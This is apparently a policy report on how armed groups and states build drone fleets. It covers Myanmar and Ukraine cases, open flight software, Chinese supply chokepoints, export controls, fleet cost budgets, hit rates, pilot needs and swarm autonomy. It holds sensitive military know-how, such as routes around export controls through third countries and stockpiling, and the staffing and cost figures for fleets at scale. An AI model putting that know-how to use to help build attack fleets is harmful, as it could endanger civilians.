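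Myanmar rebels' homemade drones could reach important targets, but in small numbers. In April 2024 the rebels sent as many as 29 to attack the capital, according to Chen's *Myanmar Rebels Send Attack UAS To Capital*. Kadidal's *UAV attack on Myanmar capital part of co-ordinated effort, says official* describes the aircraft as 3D-printed. That November, a raid with 24 drones damaged two military aircraft and two weapons factories. The raid took nearly a year to plan, and the rebels lost a dozen drones in the trials and the raid, according to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025).

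Downloaded manuals and printers helped Myanmar's rebel armies get started, but when they needed large numbers of drones, they bought them. In their largest offensive, which began in late 2023, they mainly used finished agricultural drones from Chinese sellers. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) estimates that the rebels dropped more than 20,000 bombs.

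### Ten machines or ten thousand

Suppose flight software as good as the free programs would cost $2 million to write. Using the free software would save a group that builds ten drones $200,000 per drone, which may determine whether it can build any at all. The saving falls to $200 per drone for a builder of ten thousand, and to $2 for a builder of a million. The builder of ten thousand would still have to spend $4 million on the drones themselves, at SkyFall's $400 each.

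Cheap parts matter at every scale, probably more than openness does. A group without open flight software could still buy finished drones with the manufacturer's own software, as Myanmar's rebels did, but open software would be of little use without cheap motors, cameras and batteries. Righetti and Boulanin also regard the falling price of commercial drones as the main reason for their spread in Ukraine.

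Builders and pilots also need knowledge that comes from practice and is hard to write down. Kempkey and colleagues argue that people in war zones learn to use equipment under real conditions, which open sources cannot teach. They find that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has moved between conflicts so far. For example, much of the information HTS needed was already online, yet Ukraine reportedly still sent it 20 people. AI assistants may make some of this expertise easier to acquire, but people still have to build and test the machines.

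Repair work also grows with the size of the fleet. About 80% of the drones from the Ukrainian home-assembly course were good enough to use. At that rate, one person could repair the two or so faulty drones in a batch of ten, but a group building 10,000 would have about 2,000 to repair and would need a repair department.

Cat Buchatskiy, an analyst at the Ukrainian research group Snake Island, says in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* that Ukraine's drone industry "is not a garage shop industry." Buchatskiy describes underground production lines with hundreds of employees and one factory that makes 10,000 drones a month. The biggest FPV makers had free code, state contracts and a large supply of software engineers, but they still needed two to three years to reach full production. Military units then take many of the finished drones apart and rebuild them for their own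 missions.

A drone design is of little use without supplies, as Myanmar's rebels found. In 2025 they still knew how to build their drones, but they were losing their advantage, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*. China had restricted exports at the junta's request. The price of an agricultural drone had risen from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250, an expert told ACLED. The army had also put jammers around its larger bases. One small group went back to fighting on the ground after jammers brought down seven of its drones.

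Open software could matter more to large fleets if it made them easier to command. Today's free programs mostly help people build and fly individual aircraft. If a dependable free program let one pilot handle many drones, anyone who already had the drones would need fewer pilots. The number of pilots saved would grow with the fleet, whereas free flight software offers only a one-off saving. Releasing such a program would therefore deserve much more caution than releasing another printable airframe.

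### Proposed restraints

Righetti and Boulanin describe several options between open and closed research. One is staged release, in which developers publish part of their work, watch for misuse, and add safeguards before releasing more. OpenAI did this with its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Developers can also publish a less capable version or leave out dangerous details. These measures work only before the full release, because nobody can recall a file once others have copied it.

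Another option is to check people's identities and ask why they want risky code or data before giving it to them. Companies that make synthetic DNA already do this. Ukraine's TrophyLab, a government platform for sharing research on captured Russian weapons, accepts users only by application and had admitted 376 foreign companies and agencies by autumn 2026, according to Chapple's *Trophylab*. Some of the volunteer printing networks vet new members before showing them design files. Checks are practical when there are only hundreds of users and they have good reasons to keep the material secret. They would be much harder to run for software that hobbyists download worldwide, and a single approved user could leak it. They could also shut out students and independent researchers who have no well-known institution to vouch for them.

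Journals, conferences and preprint servers could screen robotics papers before publication, as the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv already do for health and biosecurity risks. In one version, the field would sort research into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk, with stricter treatment at each higher level. But a method for navigating by camera can guide a rescue drone as well as an attack drone, so reviewers strict enough to stop much dangerous work would also block a lot of useful science. Righetti and Boulanin also warn that companies or governments might use screening as an excuse to keep their research closed.

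Licences can forbid certain uses, such as fitting weapons to a robot. A developer could then sue anyone who broke the terms, or refuse them updates. That threat might influence a company that cares about its reputation, but an army at war is unlikely to obey a software licence, and an armed group has little reason to fear a lawsuit. The standard definition of open-source software also excludes licences that ban particular fields of use, so a project that added such a ban would no longer count as open source and might lose contributors.

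Finally, roboticists could agree on uses they would refuse to support. Several manufacturers have already pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and still disagree about what to ban, so agreement across the whole field of robotics would be difficult too. A voluntary agreement would also be hard to enforce in court, but it could apply across borders without waiting for a treaty.

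Righetti and Boulanin also recommend less contentious steps, including teaching robotics students about misuse, asking for risk assessments in grant applications, and giving awards for good assessments. They also recommend keeping a systematic record of real misuse. Without one, it is hard to tell how often open code, rather than a commercial drone, made an attack possible.

### Who benefits from openness

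Closing robotics research would hurt scientists first, because they rely on each other's code to check results and build on them. It would also concentrate knowledge in large companies and powerful states, because they can afford to write their own software and a small country under attack often can't. OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that accessible technology lets independent actors produce weapons that only states once had, but also calls it a powerful aid to outnumbered forces.

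Ukraine is the strongest example of that benefit. It had almost no drone industry when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. It has since had more success making flight controllers, the small computers that run a drone's flight software, than making motors or batteries. Buchatskiy links this to the country's software and engineering talent. Free programs such as Betaflight probably helped too, because local manufacturers could make the computers without writing the software for them.

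Ukraine's defence ministry shares its most sensitive material only with partners it has approved. Muir calls TrophyLab "open-source warfare", a term the analyst John Robb originally used for insurgents, but the platform is closed to the general public. Its success is better evidence for sharing among allies than for publishing everything.

Designs that help a weaker side can also reach its enemies. One of the Myanmar rebels' drones follows a Ukrainian model, according to The Diplomat (2025). The country's military later used one-way attack drones that resembled the rebels' drones, and the rebels concluded that it was copying them. However, ACLED notes that both sides may have drawn on the same foreign sources. The military also had arms factories, Chinese technical help and enough money to buy 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones in its first large order.

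## Which parts and factories still limit who can build at scale?

Hundreds of Ukrainian companies can assemble a drone, but nearly all rely on Chinese parts or materials, especially for motor magnets and thermal cameras. This dependence could badly slow a country that wants millions of drones, though it matters little to a group that wants a few hundred.

A part or material is a chokepoint when so few suppliers make it that they can limit everyone else's production.

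### How much Ukraine buys from China

The most detailed survey, Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* (2025), draws on answers from 30 Ukrainian manufacturers and 13 hour-long interviews, checked against customs records. Of the 30 manufacturers, 29 (the often-quoted 97%) named China as a main source of imported parts. The sample is small, and the industry association that helped with the survey wants foreign investment in Ukrainian factories, but the result leaves little doubt that China is a main source of parts for most Ukrainian manufacturers.

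According to the customs records, 88.9% of imported drone parts by value came from China between January and May 2024. This share isn't comparable with the 97% for 2022, the first year of the war, because that figure refers to complete drones. FDD (2025), an American think tank, nevertheless calls the difference a slight decline.

The share of parts coming directly from China has since dropped to about 38% in the first half of 2025 and 28% in the first eight months of 2026. Kullab (2026) gives the 2026 figure in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?* and warns that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. The true share is therefore higher than 28%, perhaps much higher.

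The table simplifies the Snake Island Institute's list of suppliers.

| Part | Main suppliers | What Ukrainian companies do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Ukraine, China | Nearly everything, though they import carbon fibre |
| Motors | China, Ukraine | Build some motors with imported magnets and copper wire |
| Battery | China, South Korea, Ukraine | Assemble packs from imported cells |
| Flight controller | China, Australia, Ukraine | Assemble and program boards with imported chips |
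| Thermal camera | China, Ukraine | Design cameras around imported sensors and lenses |
| Radio and video link | China, Ukraine, United States | Make simpler transmitters with imported chips |

Ukrainian companies have mostly taken over design and final assembly, while the materials and the most specialised components still come from abroad.

### Motors and magnets

A drone's motor turns because electric current in its copper coils pushes against permanent magnets. The magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, because cheaper types are too weak for their weight. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* estimates that each small motor uses 5 to 15 grams of magnet, or 20 to 60 grams for a drone with four motors. It also cites a US Commerce Department estimate that China makes about 90% of the world's sintered magnets, the main type. The Snake Island Institute puts China's share of all neodymium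 magnets at over 80%, and says that China refines 98% of the world's rare earths. A new mine in another country therefore does little to reduce dependence on China if its ore is still refined there.

The motors are easier to make than the magnets, at least in small numbers. A dedicated hobbyist can assemble a motor by hand, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI that draws on interviews with 18 experts, many from drone companies. One of the experts, Allan Evans of the American company Unusual Machines, said the hard part was making 10,000 identical motors at an acceptable cost.

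Ukraine had no motor manufacturers in 2023. Motor-G began mass production in December 2024, and by autumn 2025 it was approaching 100,000 motors a month, enough for 25,000 drones. The defence minister wanted the country to make 400,000 drones a month, which would take about 1.6 million motors. Motor-G's motors also cost more, at about $150 compared with $70 for a Chinese equivalent (DroneXL, 2026). Those must be fairly large motors, since four at $150 would cost more than a whole basic FPV drone.

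Magnets have been even harder to replace. Vyriy, a Ukrainian manufacturer, set out in 2024 to build a drone entirely from local parts, but still had to use Chinese magnets and some Chinese electronics.

Drones need a tiny fraction of the world's magnets. Tollast and the drone specialist Michael Dewhirst estimate that all the drones Ukraine and NATO countries have announced plans to buy could require 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027, or more if many of the drones are large. That would be almost 30% of Europe's output but only about 0.2% of the 300,000 tonnes that China made in 2024. European factories could in principle make all of these magnets if they could get the refined metals, but carmakers have first claim on much of the factories' output.

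### Batteries, chips and cameras

Battery cells are easier to replace, because three of the world's five largest cell makers are South Korean or Japanese. Ukrainian companies already build packs from Samsung and Taiwanese Molicel cells, at prices similar to imported packs. But CSIS reports that China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite for anodes, the electrodes that hold the lithium when a battery is charged. Cells made in South Korea may therefore still depend on materials refined in China.

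Replacing a battery supplier can take months, even though several countries make suitable cells. China cut off battery supplies to Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in October 2024 over the company's sales to Taiwan, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*. Skydio had to plan on rationing batteries for about six months, until spring 2025. RFE/RL (2024) reported that the cut-off delayed deliveries to customers, including the US military.

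Flight controllers use cheap, older types of chip, often from a mix of countries. The Snake Island Institute examined the specifications of a controller from the Ukrainian company Tykho. The processor came from a European company, the motion sensors from a Japanese one and the pressure sensor from a German one. The only clearly Chinese chip was the one that displays speed and battery level over the pilot's video. Western and Japanese companies don't make a dedicated equivalent because the market is too small. They make substitutes for other small parts, but a Chinese power transistor costs 20 to 30 cents and a Western one costs $1 to $1.50.

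A chip's brand may not show where it was made. STMicroelectronics, the European company whose processors are standard in flight controllers, has begun making them in China as well. Tollast cites a US Commerce Department survey in which 44% of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a drone as free of Chinese parts without knowing that it contains some.

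Thermal cameras are harder to replace than ordinary cameras, many of which use sensors made by Japan's Sony. Ukrainian companies design good thermal cameras but import the heat-detecting sensors and the lenses. The lenses often use germanium, and China controls over 80% of the world's germanium production. Andrii Taganskyi of Odd Systems, a Ukrainian camera maker, told Kullab that Europe produces about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, while Ukraine alone needs an estimated 4 million. American and South Korean camera makers also depend on Chinese germanium. Western companies have a chokepoint of their own in some high-performance infrared detectors, which come from a handful of factories that take years to expand.

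Half of the surveyed manufacturers buy communication equipment, such as radios, from Ukrainian companies, but those companies import specialised amplifiers, filters and circuit boards. Drones controlled through optical cables need imported fibre. Some Ukrainian buyers say that Russians outbid them for Chinese fibre even after the seller had accepted the Ukrainian offer.

Ground robots have similar weaknesses. Ukrainian workshops build the chassis and armour but import powerful motors and durable radios. Humanoid robots have a motor at most joints, so each one is likely to need more magnets than a small drone.

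### China's export restrictions

China has tightened its export controls in steps since 2023. In September 2024 it restricted exports of flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras, which made it harder to send many of these parts by parcel post. Kyiv Post reported that Chinese companies were also cutting sales of drone parts to the United States and Europe around the end of that year. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and some neodymium magnets, and customs approval could then delay a shipment by weeks.

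In Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine’s last drone supply route after flooding Russia* (2025), the co-founder of a Ukrainian defence industry network said that China had also begun to prohibit sales to Poland and the Baltic states because companies there were passing parts to Ukraine. If so, the ban has not stopped every shipment, since parts that are probably Chinese were still arriving through Poland in 2026.

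Of the 30 manufacturers in the Snake Island survey, 12 reported delays from China and seven reported problems with customs or logistics. The effect on prices is less clear. CSIS links the September 2024 restrictions to reports that some parts had tripled in price, but Ukrainian manufacturers were already reporting such increases in February 2024. Vyriy's head, Oleksii Babenko, said in 2025 that buying through third countries added only 1% or 2% to the price, and that delays were the bigger problem.

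Ukraine's output more than quadrupled between 2024 and mid-2026 despite China's restrictions, which evidently delayed Ukrainian companies and raised their costs but did not stop them. A complete embargo might do far more damage, but China has not imposed one.

### Different treatment for Russia

On paper, the restrictions apply to both Russia and Ukraine. The popular comparison that suggests otherwise uses figures from before the September 2024 restrictions and counts only China's direct shipments, $14.5 million worth of drones to Russia and $200,000 worth to Ukraine. CSIS dates those figures to 2023. Tollast dates the $14.5 million to the first half of 2024 but cites a newspaper article from September 2023, so the earlier date is almost certainly right. Ukraine was also buying drones through resellers, so many that its prime minister claimed the country bought 60% of DJI's output in 2023.

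The parts trade provides better evidence of unequal treatment. The Snake Island Institute reports that Chinese companies sent at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone makers in 2023 and 2024. Russian buyers have also bought whole factories. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF, was negotiating for the full output of a Chinese plant that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russians bought the plant. Another Chinese supplier told Babenko that motors were suddenly available with almost no wait, because its large Russian customer had bought the production lines and moved at least one factory to Russia.

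Russian companies can often pay more, which may explain some of this, but politics probably matters too. Euromaidan Press reports that China's foreign minister told the EU's foreign policy chief in July 2025 that China could not accept a Russian defeat. Experts told Kullab that Russia depends on Chinese parts even more than Ukraine does. However, Russia has less reason to fear that China will cut it off.

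### Home production and other suppliers

Ukrainian companies have responded by buying through intermediaries in countries such as Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and by making more parts themselves. Vyriy relied on China for almost 90% of its components three years ago and now gets 70% to 80% from Ukrainian makers. Defence24 reports that several Ukrainian companies build drones with no Chinese components at all. Such claims usually refer to finished parts, so a motor counted as Ukrainian can still contain Chinese magnets.

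Ukraine's own tax rules have slowed the change. Parliament exempted finished drone parts from import duty and value-added tax in 2023, but not the raw materials for making them. A company that imports magnets to build motors therefore pays tax that a company importing finished Chinese motors avoids.

Cost is the larger obstacle. Of the surveyed manufacturers, 77% would stop buying from China if competitive alternatives existed. Yakovenko estimates that a complete switch to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60% and cut production by a similar amount. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (August 2026) reported that the European Union had granted Ukraine an exemption to buy Chinese drone components.

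Taiwan is an obvious alternative to China because it leads the world in chipmaking, but its drone industry is small and expected to make about 10,000 military drones in 2025. A factory for older types of chips costs about 20% more to run in Taiwan than in China, and the video chips Taiwanese drone makers buy can cost up to ten times as much as DJI's designs.

The United States also started from a low base. In mid-2025, its three leading makers of small multirotor drones could together produce about 48,000 a year. SkyFall now makes that many in under two weeks. American orders have grown since, but the first Drone Dominance deliveries ran late, probably because manufacturers lacked non-Chinese parts. The government has guaranteed high prices to a company that mines and refines rare earths, but American factories were on course to meet only about 10% of the country's demand for magnets in 2025.

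### Hundreds or millions

Free designs and local workshops let many groups assemble drones, but few countries can supply the parts in large numbers. China therefore has nearly enough control over that supply to cap how many drones most other countries can build.

The parts are hard to control because they are ordinary civilian goods. Factories make motors, cells and cameras in huge numbers for toys, power tools and cars, and no customs service can inspect them all. If a small drone contains 40 grams of magnets, a group building 300 drones needs 12 kilograms of magnets and 1,200 motors. Motor-G makes that many motors in less than half a day. A single large wind turbine can contain as much magnet material as 10,000 such drones.

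The objection holds for a few hundred drones. The Syrian and Myanmar rebels built their early drones from parts they bought in small quantities, and stopping such purchases would be nearly impossible. But even at that scale, groups that buy finished products can be vulnerable, as Myanmar's rebels were when China restricted exports of agricultural drones. These large drones come from few manufacturers and are much easier to spot at a border than a bag of motors.

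The limit becomes serious between tens of thousands and a few million drones a year, depending on the equipment. A builder of simple daytime drones could probably make large numbers of them with Ukrainian motors and Korean cells. Putting thermal cameras on a million drones would take more sensors than Europe makes in a year.

### Supply as a deliberate control

Magnets look like the best chokepoint for governments that want to stop someone from building a dangerous fleet, because they have no good substitute and China makes nearly all of them. But restricting them would be difficult because a fleet needs so few. Ten million drones would require about 400 tonnes of magnets, which would fit in roughly twenty lorries. China could ask exporters to identify the final user, but a patient buyer could collect that amount through third countries or stockpile it in advance.

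A control on battery cells would need cooperation from China, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and officials would have to distinguish cells for drones from cells for electric bicycles. But cells lose capacity with age, so stockpiling them wouldn't get around a control indefinitely.

Western governments have already tried to control chip exports. IISS (2025), a defence research institute, says 39 countries jointly restrict exports to Russia. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that the sanctions raised costs and complicated deliveries for Russia's version of the Shahed. But Russia increasingly replaced the Western parts with Chinese ones, which made up 65% of the foreign electronics by May 2026. Controls on ordinary chips are therefore unlikely to work without China's cooperation.

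The more powerful processors that run target recognition and navigation come from fewer companies. Restricting them might hold back the software that lets one person manage many drones more than it limits the number of drones. But China has a cheaper alternative. Tollast notes that some Russian drones already use the Orange Pi, a Chinese computer board, for autonomous flight.

China, the largest producer, would hold most of these controls. They could keep other countries' fleets small but would not limit China's own. Tollast cites a report that China has ordered one million small drones for delivery by 2026.

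They would also work much better against an army at war than against a government that already had its drones. According to DroneXL, Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, which would exhaust a stock of 500,000 in eight weeks. A ruler who used the same stock against unarmed civilians would lose few drones and might not need new ones for years. Replacement batteries would probably run short first.

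## What does a fleet need besides machines?

A fleet needs crews to fly it, mechanics to keep it working, radio links, reconnaissance to find targets, and a steady supply of replacements. Buying ten million small drones costs $4 billion at $400 each, or $50 billion at $5,000 each, excluding the cost of operating them.

### A rough yearly budget

The yearly cost of a fleet at war is roughly:

machines lost × unit price + operators and support staff + communications, targeting, repair and storage

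Only the two unit prices in the table below come from real purchases; the rest are assumptions. Suppose an army uses up its whole fleet within a year. A crew of three launches about three drones a day, or 1,000 a year, and three more people load, charge, repair and transport them. Each person costs $30,000 a year. A command centre, software and a training school cost $10 million a year, however small the fleet is. Radios, reconnaissance, spare parts and storage add $100 per drone.

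| Drones used in a year | Unit price | Machines | Staff | Communications, targeting, repair and storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $400 | $4 million | $1.8 million (60 people) | $11 million | $17 million |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $50 million | $1.8 million | $11 million | $63 million |
| 1 million | $400 | $400 million | $180 million (6,000 people) | $110 million | $690 million |
| 1 million | $5,000 | $5 billion | $180 million | $110 million | $5.3 billion |
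| 10 million | $400 | $4 billion | $1.8 billion (60,000 people) | $1 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 10 million | $5,000 | $50 billion | $1.8 billion | $1 billion | $52.8 billion |

Overheads are the largest cost for the smallest fleet of $400 drones, because even a small force needs a command centre and a school. Machines are the largest cost in every other row. At $5,000 each, they make up about 95% of the cost of the two larger fleets, so cutting staff would save little. At $400 each, they make up less than 60%, and staff account for about a quarter.

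The staff share of the cost depends heavily on how many drones each crew launches. One crew and its support cost $180,000 a year, as much as 450 drones at $400 each. A crew that launches fewer than about nine drones a week therefore costs more than the drones it uses, and bad weather or jamming could easily keep it below that rate. At $5,000 per drone, the threshold is 36 launches a year.

### What a hit costs

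Because many drones miss or never arrive, each hit costs much more than a single drone. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its flights. In 43% of them, the drone hit its target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. In about 10%, the drone arrived but the warhead failed. Ukrainian jammers or signals from other drones caused roughly another 6% of the failures.

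Each flight used about $500 worth of equipment, which came to about $1,160 per hit. A quarter of the drones had faults that kept them on the ground. Throwing them all away would have raised the cost per hit to about $1,550, but the team repaired some and took parts from others.

Most of the team's flights were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. Jajcay estimates that at most one flight in ten made the kind of precision strike that justifies an FPV, which puts the cost of each such strike at $5,000 or more. A mortar shell costs less than $100. These results come from one team, and guidance has improved since, but so has vehicle protection. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) gives a typical success rate of 20% to 50% for FPVs in Ukraine, but also cites data from Ukrainian special forces showing that it takes 10 to 15 FPVs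 to stop a heavily protected armoured vehicle.

Long-range drones face air defences for much longer. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* found that Shaheds hit their targets less than 10% of the time up to the end of 2024. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counts 886 hits from 5,131 launches that month, a rate of about 17%. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended Russian site, about 10 get through, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

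| Drone and target | Share that hit or arrive | Cost of each drone or flight | Cost per hit or arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV, Jajcay's team | 43% | $500 | About $1,160 |
| FPV against a heavily protected vehicle | 10 to 15 drones per vehicle | $400 | $4,000 to $6,000 |
| Shahed, 2022 to 2024 | Under 10% | $35,000 | Over $350,000 |
| Shahed, December 2025 | 17% | $35,000 | About $200,000 |
| Ukrainian long-range drone, well-defended site | 7% to 10% | $20,000 to $80,000 | $200,000 to $1.2 million |

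The December figure is probably too high, since some of the launches were cheaper decoys. Cost per hit also leaves out the benefit of failed drones that draw fire and use up the defender's ammunition. CSIS still rates the Shahed as the most cost-effective munition in Russia's long-range arsenal.

Interceptor drones now cause many of the losses. ThePrint reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, the country's interceptors destroyed 33,000 drones of various types in March 2026, more than 1,000 a day. Avoiding jammers has also become more expensive. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool of optical cable has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. At those prices, even a cable-controlled drone that never missed would be cheaper per hit only if fewer than one in eight radio-controlled drones hit their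 targets.

A low success rate also uses up pilots' time. *Modeling the Lethality* estimates that to disable 450 protected vehicles, an army whose weapons did worse than expected would need about 3,200 FPVs for $3.8 million, or about 1,000 loitering munitions (sturdier military one-way drones) for $42 million. The inputs are rough estimates, and the totals leave out logistics. The FPVs cost less than a tenth as much but require about three times as many flights, so an army with plenty of money and few pilots might well choose the loitering munitions.

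### Pilots and the people around them

In good conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes to carry out a strike, from request to impact. Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. At 15 minutes each, 200,000 drones would take 50,000 hours of work a month, which about 200 crews could do in daily eight-hour shifts.

The real number of crews must be many times higher, because FPV crews must work within about 10 km of their targets and so are spread along the whole front. They also spend much of their time waiting. As many as a dozen teams in Jajcay's area competed for a handful of radio frequencies, and a crew could wait half an hour for a free one. When Ukrainian forces switched on their own jammers, nobody could fly, sometimes for hours. Adding drones makes the frequencies more crowded, so an army that doubles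 its drones and pilots may get much less than twice as many strikes.

A basic Ukrainian pilot course lasts about five weeks, and becoming highly skilled takes months. Most of the pilots Jajcay met had skipped the course and learned at the front. Pilots also depend on a navigator, who watches video from reconnaissance drones and gives directions. In the budget above, ten million drones a year need 10,000 crews. Giving all their pilots the basic course in one year would take a school with about 1,000 places, and the army would have to keep training replacements.

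Crews are also targets. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that Russia's Rubicon Centre, an elite drone unit, hunts Ukrainian drone operators. It also describes a Russian attack near Pokrovsk that brought in hundreds of drone operators using a frequency the Ukrainians could not yet jam. Several villages fell before the defenders adapted.

Somebody also has to find the targets. Molloy reports that drones supply 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, so a large part of a fleet has to watch rather than attack. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans think Russia's experienced reconnaissance staff could put it in a far stronger position in its next war than in 2022, if it keeps them. Although an army can store drones for years, its specialists may leave when the war ends.

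### What each step of autonomy removes

**Automated navigation** spares pilots most of the flying. If a 20-minute flight needs manual control only for the last four minutes, one pilot can handle five drones that arrive one after another. The Ukrainian defence ministry's cargo system works on this principle. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has one operator run a raid by five bombers to save manpower.

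**Terminal guidance** removes the hardest part of the pilot's job. Jajcay's drones often lost their radio link near the ground, just when the pilot needed precise control. Somebody still has to find and choose each target, so the number of pilots per drone barely changes. But more drones hit their targets, which can be worth more than replacing the pilots. Doubling the hit rate would let an army do the same damage with five million drones instead of ten million, saving about $3.4 billion at $400 each, whereas eliminating every pilot and navigator from the larger fleet would save $900 million.

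**Swarm coordination** lets a fleet operate with a much smaller crew. According to The Decoder, software from the Ukrainian-American company Swarmer cuts the number of people needed for a strike from nine to three (a planner, a navigator and a pilot). Most of these strikes use three to eight drones, so an eight-drone strike needs fewer than one person for every two drones.

**Autonomous target selection** removes the person who approves each attack, so a drone can attack without a radio link. This is a greater advantage than the reduction in staff, which is small because one person can already approve attacks by many drones.

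A fleet still needs support staff to change batteries and load warheads, which this software doesn't do. They make up half of the people in the budget, so even a fleet that flew itself would need 30,000 people to use ten million drones a year.

Staff matter much more in a fleet that loses few machines. Suppose a government owns a million $400 patrol drones, loses 5% a year, and keeps 10,000 in the air around the clock. Replacing the lost drones costs $20 million a year. If each pilot flies one drone, and each post takes five pilots to cover nights, weekends and leave, the government needs 50,000 pilots, at a cost of $1.5 billion. If each pilot can handle 50 drones, it needs only 1,000. But if the drones land every half hour for a new battery, and each change takes one person three minutes, it also needs 5,000 people across all shifts to change batteries, until machines take over that work.

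### Coordinated attacks in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces first used Swarmer's drone software in 2024 to lay mines, and later used it to attack troops, equipment and infrastructure, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A typical attack used three drones and the largest used eight, though Swarmer had tested 25 and was preparing a test with 100. The operator chooses an area and approves the attack, and the drones divide the tasks among themselves. If one fails, another takes over its task.

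Counts of these missions range from more than a hundred in The Decoder to more than 10,000 in SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* and more than 100,000 since April 2024 in Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The dates differ, but the larger figures probably also include flights in which drones used the company's software without acting as a group.

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) argues that fully coordinated attacks on a large scale have not happened yet. Russia launches hundreds of Shaheds at a time, but they mostly follow preplanned routes, and there is no public evidence that they divide up targets in flight. Ukraine has drones that do coordinate, but only in small groups. In Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality* (May 2026), the head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre says that swarms are still in testing, and a Ukrainian deputy commander-in-chief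 expects mass use "in the coming years". Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a rival company, calls swarms "totally overhyped".

Fink and Westlake (2026), by contrast, argue in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that NATO must catch up quickly. Alex Fink heads Swarmer's American business, so he has an interest in saying this. But the disagreement is also partly about definitions. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, defines a swarm as a group in which every member knows everything about the others and can decide without a leader. Three drones can meet that definition, while most sceptics are thinking of hundreds.

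Kupriienko's definition also helps to explain why swarms are hard to enlarge. If every drone sends a separate message to every other drone, three drones exchange 6 messages per update, 25 exchange 600, and 100 exchange 9,900. At one stage, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. Engineers can reduce the traffic by sending summaries or dividing the swarm into smaller groups, but then each drone has less information about the rest.

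### Why choosing a target is hard

Even Fink says the technology is "definitely not at the point" where people can trust it to decide what is a valid target. In Swarmer's systems, either pilots take over for the attack, or operators pick the targets and the drones do the rest.

Targeting is difficult partly because most things in an area may not be legitimate targets. Suppose a drone searches a district with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. Its software recognises every military truck and mistakes only 1% of the civilian vehicles for one. It will still pick out 20 vehicles, and half will be civilian. On an empty road near the front, the same software might make almost no mistakes, so a good result there is weak evidence of how the drone would perform in a town.

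The enemy also has an incentive to confuse the software. Russian vehicles now carry nets, bars and padding against drones, according to RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*. These additions can make them look quite different from the vehicles in older training images. Even when the software recognises an object correctly, attacking it may be unlawful. As Small Wars Journal points out, the laws of war also require a judgment about proportionality, which is whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. That judgment depends on the commander's plan and on who else is nearby, much of which may not be visible from the drone.

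### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains why buying the machines is only part of the problem. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that anyone adopting a military innovation needs enough money to buy or build the technology and enough organisational capacity to change how they recruit, train and fight. An expensive innovation spreads mainly among rich states, while others look for alternatives such as alliances. A cheap innovation that requires a major reorganisation spreads to those flexible enough to make the change. Suicide bombing, one of Horowitz's cases, costs little, but many established armed groups resisted it.

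Cheap drones have greatly lowered the financial barrier, but the organisational barrier remains. On the assumptions above, a force that uses 10,000 drones a year costs about $17 million, which many states and companies and some armed groups could afford. Ukraine had no formal specialisation for drone operators before the war. Molloy describes how it created dedicated military jobs for particular types of drone, placed drone companies inside its brigades, and set up the Unmanned Systems Forces, the world's first separate military branch for uncrewed systems. It did this during an invasion, when older branches were less able to defend their budgets than in peacetime.

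The organisational barrier also rises with the size of the fleet. The 60 people who run 10,000 drones can know one another and learn by watching. An organisation of 60,000 people needs recruiters, instructors, inspectors, and agreed procedures so that its units don't jam each other.

Organisational capacity is hard to measure, however. Horowitz judged the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age, reasoning that older organisations are more rigid. Critics in a debate published by H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better measure. A large new armed group should adapt easily if judged by its age but slowly if judged by its size. The theory of organisational capacity is therefore better at explaining why many drone buyers will fail to build a fleet than at predicting which ones will fail.

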